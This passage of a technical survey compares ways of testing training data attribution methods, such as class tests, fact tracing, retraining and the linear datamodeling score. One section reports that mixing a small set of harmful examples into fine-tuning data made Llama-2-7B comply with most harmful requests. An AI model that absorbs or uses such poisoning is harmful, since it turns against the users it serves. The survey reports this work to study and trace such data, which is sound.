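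This explains how the test can give a perfect result for a poor model. Hanawa and colleagues' logistic regression classified only 35% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, yet the gradient cosine had a success rate of 1.00, even in the version of the test that requires ten examples of the predicted class. For a deep network, the formula holds only for the last layer, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine was still important in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where it tended to be higher for pairs of the same class.

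The following control is an illustration, not a published result. A scorer uses only the labels, without the emails' contents, gradients or a trained model. It gives a training example −1 if its class matches the test item's and 0 if it doesn't. For the test invoice above, it gives −1 to the three training invoices and 0 to the three newsletters. All nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1.0, and recall is also 1.0. If the scorer uses the model's predicted label as the test item's class, it also passes the identical class test every time.

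DataInf couldn't have copied labels in this way on the text tasks, because the loss measures how well Llama predicts words, and the class isn't a separate label. But if problems of the same class have similar wording, a scorer that compared only the words might still do very well. The same might be true of related tests that look for training texts with the same topic or fact.

A method's formula can also favour same-class examples, which are the right answers in this test. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) presented a fast attribution method that later became part of a framework called DualXDA. The method replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the training examples near or on the wrong side of its boundary. To explain a decision for class $c$, it multiplies the similarity between the training and test examples' hidden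 layers by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive or zero if the training example's label is $c$, and negative or zero otherwise.

Many networks set negative values in their hidden layers to zero, so the similarity can't be negative either. No example of another class can then have a positive score, and DualView should pass the identical class test almost automatically. Its reported success rate was 0.979 on handwritten digits and 0.868 on CIFAR-10. A score based on gradient similarity had the same rate on the digits, and a compressed version of that score matched DualView on both datasets. This suggests that something other than the methods limited the success rates. The calculation may have used the images' true classes, so that each of the network's own mistakes counted as a failure.

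### Long gradients

Hanawa and colleagues traced the influence function's failures mainly to the length of the gradients. The influence function and the gradient dot product can both be written as the dot product of two lists of numbers $\phi$. For the gradient dot product, $\phi$ is the gradient itself, and for the influence function it is the gradient multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$. A training example $j$ of the wrong class must outrank an example $i$ of the right class if

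$$\lVert \phi_i \rVert < \lVert \phi_j \rVert \cos(\phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_j)$$

Suppose the test gradient has a length of 1. A same-class example with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.9, while an example of another class with length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 has a dot product of 2. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, very few photographs had such long gradients, but the influence function and the gradient dot product selected only those. The same photographs ranked highest for many test pictures of different classes.

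Dividing by the length often helped a great deal. The cosine version of the influence function raised the success rate on the identical class test from 0.09 to 0.82 for the digit network, and from 0.29 to 0.99 for a network that sorts questions by type. It only raised the rate from 0.10 to 0.12 for the CIFAR-10 network, so length can't be the whole problem there. The inverse Hessian also changes the directions of the gradients, magnifying the components along which the loss is almost flat, and this may have hidden the similarities between photographs of the same class.

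Long gradients can reflect a real effect, even though these results make them look like a fault. In the example with lengths 1 and 20, one small training step on the longer gradient would lower the test loss more than twice as much as a step on the shorter one. The dot product estimates that effect correctly but still fails the identical class test. The gradient cosine gave the same score to all three clean points on the line, although their true influence differed greatly.

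The few photographs that ranked highest for so many test pictures may therefore have had a large effect on all of them, or the scores may have overstated that effect. Hanawa and colleagues' tests can't show which is true, because they don't compare the scores with the results of retraining.

Length also helps explain why the two proxy tests can favour different methods. Yolcu and colleagues ran both tests on several methods. For the mislabelled-example test, they ranked the training images by the total size of each image's scores over the test set, then rescaled the result so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

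| Dataset and method | Identical class | Mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, influence function | 0.107 | 0.991 |
| Digits, gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, influence function | 0.835 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient similarity (compressed) | 0.868 | 0.276 |

On the digits, the influence function was nearly perfect at finding wrong labels and no better than chance on the same-class test, while gradient similarity did the opposite. Yolcu and colleagues point out that influence functions tend to give high scores to examples with a high loss. If these examples rank near the top for every test image, the method will find wrong labels easily but will often choose an image of the wrong class. Gradient similarity avoids this by dividing by the length of the training gradient. It also uses gradients of the model's outputs, which, unlike gradients of the loss, don't grow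 when a label is wrong.

The influence function did well on both tests for CIFAR-10, so a method can pass both. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that it did so badly on the digits because they computed it from only the last layer, which had far fewer parameters in that network. Someone choosing a method on the digits alone would make opposite choices depending on the test.

### When another class has more influence

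K and Søgaard raise a more basic objection, that the most influential training example may in fact belong to another class, because a model learns a class partly from examples that contrast with it. To learn which strings contain the letter "a", for instance, a model needs strings both with and without it, so the most influential string could come from either class.

They illustrate a related point about the identical instance test with a drawing of a decision boundary. A method passes this test if, when a test item is an exact copy of a training example, it ranks that example as the strongest influence. In the drawing, the copied example is a triangle some way from the boundary, and removing it hardly changes anything. Removing a plus sign close to the boundary moves the boundary a long way and can change the loss on the triangle much more. But the two points seem to belong to the same class,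 so the drawing doesn't show that an example of another class can matter most.

A small spam filter can illustrate this. Let $x$ be the number of spam-like words in an email minus the number of ordinary ones, and let the label $y$ be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email. The filter outputs $sx$, where $s$ is a slope. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of $10s^2$, which keeps the slope small. This gives $s = \sum xy / (\sum x^2 + 10)$, with both sums taken over the training emails. The training data are one spam email with $x = 1$ and one legitimate email, an invoice, with $x = -3$. The test item is a spam email with $x = 2$.

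| Training data | Slope | Output for the test email | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both emails | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| Without the spam email | 0.158 | 0.316 | 0.468 |
| Without the invoice | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.669 |

The leave-one-out influence of the invoice is 0.31, almost three times that of the training spam email (0.11). Training on either email leads the filter to associate spam-like words with spam, but the invoice is a much clearer case. Exact retraining therefore ranks the invoice first and fails the identical class test on this item, with a class-detection AUC of 0. The gradient dot product also ranks the invoice first, which is correct here, and fails the test in the same way.

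The example only works if inputs can point in opposite directions. In the two-class softmax version of this filter, the residual cosine and the input cosine between the test email and the invoice are both −1, so their product is +1. Pixel brightness and word counts are never negative, so the example can't arise in a linear classifier that uses them directly. It can arise when the data are centred around zero, which researchers often do before training.

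The calculation proves that a correct score can fail the same-class test, but it can't show how often this happens in large networks. Near-duplicates, whose leave-one-out influence is close to zero, can cause the same failure.

### What the replies answer

Hanawa and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces the people who read it. They offer the class and subclass tests only as tests of plausibility. They worry that users who read "this is a cat because that dog looked similar" will think the model has made a mistake and ignore it even when it is right. They cite 2015 research that found people tend to abandon algorithms after seeing them make errors.

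This answers K and Søgaard's objection for explanations given to users. An invoice would be a confusing explanation for why an email is spam, even if it had the larger effect. But the reply doesn't support using the test to check influence, as Kwon and colleagues do. A plausible example may also have little to do with the model. For the Kerry headline, comparing the words alone picked the same headline about Bush and Kerry as the gradient cosine did.

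Hanawa and colleagues also call their tests minimal requirements, meaning that a good score should pass them but a score that passes isn't necessarily good. The label-only control is consistent with this, because a minimal requirement can be easy to meet, but the spam filter example is not, because there the true influence fails the test. The identical class test may be a minimal requirement for explanations that show similar examples, but it can't be one for estimates of influence. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the influence function estimates influence badly.

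Hanawa and colleagues test faithfulness differently, with the model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 for explanations that highlight parts of an image. The test computes scores for the trained model and for a model with random parameters, then compares the two rankings. If the score depends on the model, the rank correlation should be close to zero. The correlation for the gradient cosine was between −0.07 and 0.04 on every dataset and model. For the raw inputs it is always 1, because they don't change with the model. A cosine that used all the hidden layers failed because its correlation reached 0.78 on the digits.

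This test rules out scores that compare only the inputs, but it might not rule out the label-only scorer. The result depends on which label the test item has when it is scored with the random model. If the item keeps the trained model's prediction as its label, the two label-only rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1 and the scorer fails. If each model uses its own prediction and there are ten equally common classes, the labels agree for about one in ten test items. The correlation is 1 for those items and −1/9 for the rest, which averages to zero, so the scorer passes.

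Hanawa and colleagues' definition leaves open whether the models share a label for the test item or each use their own prediction. The near-zero correlations for the gradient cosine suggest that each model's own prediction was used. With a shared label, the rankings should have agreed to some extent, because even a random classifier's residual cosine tends to be higher for examples with that label.

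The randomisation test also doesn't check whether a score depends on the model in the right way. A program that drew new random scores for each model would pass, since two random rankings have an average correlation of zero.

The subclass test is harder to pass by copying labels. The only labels the model and the scorer receive are A and B, so the labels can't be used to tell which pictures in group A are cats. If each group has five equally common classes, a scorer that uses only labels finds the right class about a fifth of the time. Hanawa and colleagues tested the residual cosine by itself, and it also did no better than chance. The gradient cosine's average of 0.753 must therefore come partly from other information in the gradient.

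Much of that information may be in the inputs. On the digits, the cosine of the raw pixels had a success rate of 0.95 on the subclass test with a neural network, compared with 0.97 for the gradient cosine. On one tabular dataset, the raw inputs did better, with 0.92 against 0.81 for the gradient cosine. Raw inputs fail the randomisation test, so a score that passes both tests can't rely only on labels or only on inputs. The clearest evidence that the gradients add something comes from MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the gradient cosine had a success rate of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for the raw pixels. However, its ten highest-scoring photographs all belonged to the right subclass for only 6% of the test items.

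K and Søgaard extend their objection to the subclass test, where hiding the finer classes from the network doesn't remove the problem. A network trained to tell group A from group B might learn more about cats from a contrasting picture in group B than from another cat. The test also assumes that the network distinguishes the subclasses, although it wasn't trained to. Hanawa and colleagues checked this assumption by plotting the hidden layers. They found fairly clear clusters for the digits and questions, but only vague ones for the CIFAR-10 photographs and news articles. If a network represents cats and frogs almost alike, a frog may influence its prediction for a cat as much as another cat does. A method that ranked the frog first would then be correct about influence but fail the test.

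## Relevance tests for language models

Most of the text that language models learn from has no class labels. A model may train on encyclopaedia articles, forum posts and shop listings, and nobody has marked which are relevant to the question "Which country is Tampere in?" To adapt the same-class test to such a model, researchers need another way to decide which training texts should rank first.

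Researchers have used four relevance tests for language models. Two of them count a training text as relevant if it involves the same task as the test item (another question about which country a city is in) or the same topic (an article on Tampere's trams). The two stricter tests require the text to state the same fact ("Tampere is a city in Finland") or to entail the answer, meaning that the answer follows from it. For example, "The train from Tampere to Helsinki never leaves Finland" entails that Tampere is in Finland without stating it directly.

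All of these tests assume that relevant text is influential text. If $R(q)$ is the set of training texts that count as relevant to a test item $q$, the assumption is

$$z \in R(q),\; z' \notin R(q) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{influence}(z, q) > \text{influence}(z', q)$$

Wherever this is false, a score that measured influence perfectly would lose marks.

Many of the tests use two measures from the study of search engines. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant text. If the first relevant texts for three questions are at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Recall at $k$ is usually the share of the relevant texts that appear in the top $k$.

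Two common baselines are word-overlap search and representation similarity. Word-overlap search, usually with a formula called BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the test item and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it would produce the same ranking for a model that had trained on none of the texts. Representation similarity compares the values that the model computes in its hidden layers for two texts, but it doesn't estimate what training on either text would change.

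### Influence functions against representation similarity

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared several influence scores with representation similarity. They fine-tuned two language models of about 7 billion parameters on sentences labelled with one of five emotions, and on the sentence transformations and maths problems that Kwon and colleagues had used for DataInf. They also mixed 20 harmful requests and answers into harmless instructions and checked whether the scores could be used to trace a harmful answer back to those examples.

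The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. "Top example" is the share of test items for which the highest-ranked training example was of the expected kind. "Coverage" is recall at $k$, with $k$ set to the number of training examples of that kind, as in Kwon and colleagues' test.

| Task | Top example, DataInf | Top example, representation similarity | Coverage, DataInf | Coverage, representation similarity |
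|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 48.0% |
| Sentence transformations | 39.0% | 100% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Maths problems | 99.0% | 100% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Harmful data (half the set) | 92.5% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 97.9% |
| Harmful data (8% of the set) | 7.3% | 97.7% | 13.6% | 51.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on language models, but the table shows only that the top-ranked examples weren't the ones they expected. Nobody had measured which examples were influential. Hidden layers represent what a text is about, so comparing them is a good way to find texts of the same kind, whether or not those texts changed the model.

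The harmful data give the assumption more support. After fine-tuning on the mixed data, Llama-2-7B complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the behaviour, and a score that ranks instructions for recycling paper above all of them is probably wrong. Li and colleagues made no such comparison for emotions and sentence transformations, but they did fine-tune new models on the examples that each method selected. The examples selected by representation similarity gave better models on both tasks. This shows that they were useful as a training set, but a set's usefulness also depends on how varied its examples are. A method that picks the same few examples for every test item would do badly on this test even if those examples had a large effect.

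Li and colleagues explain the poor results partly by arguing that damping makes the Hessian irrelevant. When the Hessian is flat in most directions, they argue, $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, which would reduce the influence function to the gradient dot product. This is true in the flat directions, but in a direction with curvature 10 and a damping of 0.1, the inverse is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while the approximation gives 10. DataInf builds its Hessian from the training gradients, so those gradients lie entirely in the directions that aren't flat. Li and colleagues also suggest that DataInf's earlier success on the maths problems came from matching gradients, but the gradient dot product did badly on those problems in Kwon and colleagues' experiment.

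### Tracing a fact to its source

A model must have learned any fact it knows from some text, so "same fact" is a more convincing standard than "same task". In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call the search for that text fact tracing. They took Wikipedia sentences in which every fact was already marked, hid a name in each, and fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill the gap. They tested only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The correct results for each fact were the sentences that state it.

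To save computation, each method ranked only the correct sentences and 300 others, which included the 100 best matches by word overlap. BM25 had an MRR of 0.776. TracIn had 0.486 using checkpoints from fine-tuning, and the best combination of TracIn and representation similarity had 0.677. Akyürek and colleagues also ran a control, much like the label-only scorer described earlier, that chose sentences solely by whether they contained the right answer. Its MRR was 0.145, so matching the answer alone isn't enough to pass this test.

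TracIn did better, scoring 0.624, with checkpoints from before fine-tuning, when the model still gave the wrong answers. If the test measured where the model had learned these facts, checkpoints from when it learned them should have worked at least as well. Both TracIn and representation similarity worked best on the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. This also suggests that much of their success came from matching words.

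Akyürek and colleagues saw three weaknesses in their test. The questions share many words with the correct sentences, which favours BM25, and the model might already have partly known some of the facts. It could also have inferred a fact from a sentence that doesn't count as correct, for example that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. They made a second dataset of random facts about invented entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation had several wordings. On this dataset, TracIn had an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 0.877. Of the top ten results, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25.

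The invented facts come much closer to a test of influence, because the model couldn't have learned them from anything else. However, each fact had 62 correct training examples on average, so removing any one example might have changed very little.

### One passage with the fact and 200 with the format

To complete "Tampere is located in the following country:" with "Finland", a model must name a country and choose the right one. Suppose it names a country with probability 0.9 and, when it does, chooses Finland with probability 0.8. The probability of "Finland" is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loss is $-\ln 0.72$, or about 0.33.

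One training passage states that Tampere is in Finland. Removing it lowers the second probability from 0.8 to 0.1. Another 200 passages teach the format, with lines such as "Lyon is located in the following country: France". Removing just one of them lowers the first probability from 0.9 to 0.899, and removing all 200 lowers it to 0.05.

Now suppose Tampere is better known and 50 passages state the fact. Removing one passage lowers the second probability only from 0.8 to 0.7995, but removing all 50 still lowers it to 0.1. The table shows how much the loss rises in each case.

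| Passages removed | One passage states the fact | 50 passages state the fact |
|---|---|---|
| One that states the fact | 2.08 | 0.0006 |
| One that teaches the format | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| All that state the fact | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| All 200 that teach the format | 2.89 | 2.89 |

When only one passage states the fact, exact leave-one-out influence ranks it first and gets a reciprocal rank of 1. A fact-tracing test counts the format passages as irrelevant, although the answer depends more on them as a group than on that one passage. When 50 passages state the fact, each has less influence than a format passage, so an exact ranking puts all 200 format passages first and its reciprocal rank is 1/201, or about 0.005. BM25 might rank a passage about Tampere first in both cases and get a perfect score. A same-task test would reverse these results, because it counts the format passages as relevant.

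### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured relevance and influence separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web, and asked it to complete 5,415 facts in a format like the one in the Tampere example. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They averaged this change, which they call a tail-patch score, over the ten passages each method ranked highest.

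Their own method, TrackStar, is a gradient cosine with several corrections. One correction reduces the parts of the gradient common to all the test questions, because passages that matched only the format of the questions kept ranking near the top. The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a separate model that compares the meaning of texts. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then all of C4.

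| Passages chosen by | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch score, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch score, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding text that states or entails the fact, while TrackStar's passages changed the answer more. Even the correct sentences by themselves had a tail-patch score of only +0.52%, well below that of TrackStar's passages. BM25's low score could partly reflect a shortage of correct sentences, since the Wikipedia dataset has only about 2.5 per fact and most of BM25's top ten therefore had to be other text.

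The format passages mattered less than one might expect. Correcting for the shared format raised TrackStar's MRR on Wikipedia from 0.295 to 0.365 and its tail-patch score slightly, from +0.87% to +0.90%. The passages that dropped out of the top ten therefore had no more effect than those that replaced them. This fits the example, in which a single format passage has very little effect.

Many of the other passages TrackStar selected make sense as influences even though they don't contain the answer. For a query about the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the top passage was about an orchestra from Amsterdam. For a query about the native language of a man who spoke Dutch, a passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Most of the top passages mentioned at least part of the answer, which may have made the model more likely to produce that word. Some selections were clearly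 wrong, such as a podcast about comics for a query about the city where Cadillac was formed.

The gradient dot product had an MRR of only 0.003 on C4, because it tended to select long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Its tail-patch score was also close to zero (+0.04%). Hanawa and colleagues' experiments had not settled whether examples with large gradients have large effects, but in this test they mostly didn't.

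A tail-patch score favours gradient scores, because it measures the effect of one more training step, which is very nearly what they estimate. It might also be close to zero for a passage that taught the model a fact early in training, because the model has already learned the fact by the end.

Retraining without the passages avoids this problem and had already given a similar result. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, used the fact-tracing test that Akyürek and colleagues built from Wikipedia. The method found the correct sentences less often than BM25 did. But when the researchers retrained the model without the sentences TRAK had chosen, it lost more accuracy on the facts than when they retrained it without the sentences that the test counts as correct. They took this as a fault in the benchmark.

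Scores also depend on how many sentences the method searches. Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.401 for TRAK when it searched for the correct sentences among 300 others, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million.

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with the size of the model and the amount of training. They suggest that better models rely more on passages that contain the relevant fact. If so, relevance tests may become better checks on influence as models improve. But MRR could also have risen because TrackStar's scores are more accurate for larger models.

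### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased training examples, and tracing facts to training examples. It compares influence methods with BM25, representation similarity and task-specific classifiers. No method was best on every task.

For choosing pretraining data, the best method late in training was a classifier that rates how educational a text is. Models trained on data selected with it averaged 50.63% on seven tests, against 50.26% for both the gradient cosine and BM25 and 49.83% for random selection. The gradient cosine needed about 11 times as much computation as BM25. For fine-tuning, a weighted form of representation similarity did best on two of three tasks and BM25 did best on the third.

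The toxicity task shows that a shared topic can distort influence estimates. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity scored 0.989 out of 1 at finding them. The researchers then added about 100 examples in which a model refuses a toxic request. These cover the same topics as the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. The score for representation similarity fell to 0.585, and the score for LESS, a relative of TracIn, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, barely changed (0.827 to 0.817).

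To test fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues first used the Wikipedia test from Akyürek and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.850 and LESS only 0.010. They then removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. It got 39.3% of the facts right without BM25's examples and 29.3% without LESS's, so LESS had found examples that mattered more, even though it almost never found the correct sentences. They give no result for removing random examples, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in accuracy came from retraining itself.

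They then designed a test in which matching words would help less. They chose 20 pairs of names, such as Italy and Canada, and changed the answer "Italy" to "Canada" in half of the training examples with that answer. In one altered example, a cheese called caciocavallo comes from Canada. If the model later gives Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero died, the test counts the altered examples as the correct results, even if none of them mentions Ferrero. The last column of the table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B still gave the false answers after retraining without the top ten examples for each name.

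| Method | MRR | Recall at 50 | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.826 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.965 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.303 | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.970 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.991 | 0.491 | 23.0% |

Jiao and colleagues report that influence methods consistently beat the baselines on this test, and that the test's results agree with retraining. The table supports this only in part. Representation similarity and the gradient cosine have almost the same MRR and recall, but retraining without the examples selected by the gradient cosine nearly eliminated the false answers, while retraining without those selected by representation similarity left a fifth of them. LESS has the highest MRR but did worse than representation similarity after retraining. A scorer that picked every training example with the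 answer "Canada" might also do well on MRR and recall, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### When relevance is what the user needs

Relevance tests need only one trained model and a list of relevant texts, whereas a comparison with retraining can take hundreds of training runs. Bergson, the attribution library from Quirke and colleagues, includes both kinds of test for this reason. For models too large to retrain many times, it provides a set of synthetic facts, a program for generating more, and a command that reports MRR and recall at $k$ for the training texts that entail each answer.

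Quirke and colleagues call this kind of test a proxy and write that shared words or meaning usually can't predict a text's influence. In their comparison with retrained copies of GPT-2, TrackStar had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only 0.184. A synthetic dataset, such as the one Akyürek and colleagues built with invented entities, can at least ensure that the model has no other source for a fact. The test then works well for exposing a method that misses the only possible source, but it gives little evidence of how the method would rank the many weaker influences on an ordinary answer.

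Someone checking a claim may only need text that supports it, whether or not the model learned from that text. For example, a journalist who asks a model when a bridge opened wants a passage that gives the date. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system for this kind of use. It searches the several trillion words and word fragments on which the OLMo language models were trained, and shows users the documents that match parts of an answer word for word. For these users, MRR measures success directly, and the results from Wikipedia and C4 suggest that they should choose a search engine over an influence method.

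Relevance tests help least when the model is wrong. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to find passages behind their model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. It found a passage that entailed the model's answer for only 28.5% of them, and many of those answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model had placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. A developer who wants to know where such a guess came from needs to find the text that influenced it, and there may be no text that supports it.

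## Tests based on retraining and planted causes

The most direct way to check an influence score is to change the training data and see whether the model changes as the score predicts. A researcher can remove examples and retrain, or insert examples that teach the model something it couldn't have learned elsewhere. These tests come closer to measuring influence than counting same-class examples or relevant passages does, but each relies on assumptions that can fail.

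### Removing examples and retraining

Leave-one-out correlation applies the definition of leave-one-out influence directly. The researcher retrains the model without each training example in turn, records how much the output for a test item changes, and calculates the Pearson correlation between those changes and the attribution method's scores. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with 5,000 handwritten digits in *dattri*, a paper on a library of attribution methods and tests. They used a logistic regression and a small neural network, retraining each 5,000 times. All nine methods they tested did better than chance on the logistic regression, but none did well on the neural network.

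The result for the network could mean that all nine scores are poor. It could also arise because leave-one-out influence in neural networks varies so much between random seeds that even a perfect estimate of its average across seeds might not match a single set of retrainings.

The test also covers only single removals. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, trained small language-model-style networks on chains of arithmetic steps. In one experiment there were 12 groups of training data, and two groups taught each step that a chain required. Removing any one group changed nothing because another group taught the same step, so every exact leave-one-out score was zero. Using these scores to pick four groups to train on was therefore arbitrary, and the four groups covered all the required steps only 10% of the time. The researchers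 got a complete set every time when they instead used a datamodel, a formula that predicts the result of training on any chosen subset, that allowed for interactions between up to three groups.

Another test is to remove many examples at once. The researcher takes the examples that a method ranks as most helpful for a test item, retrains without them and measures how much the loss on that item rises. Of the methods compared, the one whose chosen examples cause the largest rise when removed has found the most influential set. This checks only the top of the ranking, but that is the part most users look at. The researcher also needs to retrain without the same number of randomly chosen examples for comparison, because training on less data can raise the loss by itself.

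The brittleness test uses the same procedure to count how many removals change the model's prediction. Suppose a spam filter blocks an invoice, but lets it through when retrained without the top 5 emails in one method's ranking. If another method's ranking requires removing the top 60, the first ranking is better for this invoice. The count is only an upper limit on the number of removals needed, since a different set of three emails might have been enough. If the filter was close to undecided, the count also depends on the random seed, because retraining on the full data might have changed the prediction anyway.

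Both tests can give misleading results when examples can replace each other. If 20 emails all teach the same mistake, removing 19 of them may have no effect. A method that ranks 19 of them at the top and the last one 300th looks useless until the researcher removes the top 300 emails.

The tests also differ in how reusable their retrained models are. Researchers can use a model trained without one email to check every method on every test item, but a model trained without one method's top examples for one invoice is useful only for that method and invoice. With nine methods and 500 test images, as in the digit experiment, a removal test would take 4,500 retrainings. Finding exactly where a prediction changes in a ranking of 1,000 examples takes about ten retrainings per image, if the researcher halves the range each time.

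| Test | Models to train | Same models work for other methods and test items |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | One per training example | Yes |
| Removing top examples | One per method and test item | No |
| Brittleness | Several per method and test item | No |
| LDS | Often 50 | Yes |
| Planted cause | One | Yes |

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is popular partly because it takes relatively few retrainings. The researcher draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. Let $v(S_j)$ be the output of the model trained on $S_j$ for a test item $z'$, measured so that higher is better. To predict this output, the researcher adds up the influence scores $\tau(z, z')$ of the examples in the subset, with signs chosen so that helpful examples are positive. The LDS is the rank correlation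 $\rho$ between the actual outputs and the sums:

$$\text{LDS}(z') = \rho\Big(\big[v(S_1), \dots, v(S_m)\big],\; \Big[\sum_{z \in S_1} \tau(z, z'),\, \dots,\, \sum_{z \in S_m} \tau(z, z')\Big]\Big)$$

Researchers average the linear datamodeling score (LDS) over the test items. For a classifier, the model output used in the score is often $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct class. Deng and colleagues trained 50 models for each LDS experiment, each on a random half of the data.

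The earlier example of four points on a line illustrates the calculation. The test item is at $x = 5$ with a true value of 11, and the output $v$ is minus the test loss. Suppose the four random subsets are the ones in the table. The influence-function scores are −1.45 for (1, −1), +0.20 for (2, 4), +0.45 for (3, 6) and +0.80 for (4, 8).

| Points kept | Slope after retraining | Test loss | Sum of influence-function scores |
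|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) and (2, 4) | 1.40 | 16.00 | −1.25 |
| (1, −1) and (3, 6) | 1.70 | 6.25 | −1.00 |
| (1, −1) and (4, 8) | 1.82 | 3.54 | −0.65 |
| (3, 6) and (4, 8) | 2.00 | 1.00 | +1.25 |

The loss falls as the sum rises, so the two rankings agree completely and the LDS is 1. Suppose instead that a method gave (2, 4) a score of +0.50. The first sum would be −0.95, which is higher than the second, so the method would rank those two subsets in the wrong order. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

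$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$. Two subsets would each be one place out, so the LDS would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

TracIn and the exact leave-one-out scores also have an LDS of 1 here, although both rank (4, 8) first by size and the influence function doesn't. On these subsets, the LDS can't show which ranking is right.

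### When scores don't add up

The LDS assumes that the effect of a subset is the sum of the effects of its examples. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which this assumption makes the test useless. Suppose an email filter recognises a certain kind of invoice only if its training data include email A or B, and also C or D. The four emails are equally important, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, and any two add up to 1/2. But the filter fails if it trains on only A and B, or only C and D, and succeeds with the other four pairs. Since the predicted effect is the same for all six pairs, it can't be used to rank them and the LDS is undefined, even though the scores are exactly right.

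An experiment also measured the loss of information. Networks were trained on subsets of eight groups of arithmetic examples, and several kinds of datamodel were fitted to the results. Each datamodel was then used to predict the results for new subsets in two ways, directly and by adding up the Shapley values calculated from it. For a datamodel with interactions between pairs, the rank correlation with the actual results was 0.730 for direct predictions but only 0.377 for the sums. A purely additive datamodel scored 0.341 both ways. The LDS, which uses the sums, therefore made the two datamodels look almost equally good, although the one with interactions predicted the results of retraining far better.

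Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions, so the loss may be smaller on ordinary data. In another experiment, they trained networks on arithmetic expressions of different lengths and measured the share of the variation between subsets that no additive formula could explain. This share reached about 66% during training but was about 22% at the end. The highest Pearson correlation that any set of additive scores could reach is the square root of the share they can explain, so the limit is about 0.58 for the earlier stage and 0.88 for the end of training.

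Methods such as TracIn give each example only one score, so the LDS is a fair test of how well those scores predict the effects of subsets of the training data. But a low LDS doesn't show that the individual scores are wrong, because they may be correct for single examples even when the effect of a subset isn't the sum of its examples' separate effects.

A high LDS is also weak evidence about any single example's score. If 5,000 training examples have scores of about the same size, the correlation between the total score of a random half of the data and whether that half includes one particular example is about $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014. A correlation estimated from 50 models has a standard error of about 0.14, ten times as large. Fifty models are therefore enough to test whether the scores are right on the whole, but not to confirm that a particular example helped or harmed.

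Random halves have an advantage over the 1% removals used to test MAGIC. If the data contain two copies of an email, a random half leaves out both about a quarter of the time, so the retrained models show the pair's combined effect. But a model trained on half the data may behave differently from the one the company uses.

Training noise limits the LDS too. If differences between subsets account for a variance of $V_S$ in the outputs and differences between seeds account for $V_N$, then even a perfect prediction of the average output for each subset has a Pearson correlation of at most

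$$\sqrt{\frac{V_S}{V_S + V_N}}$$

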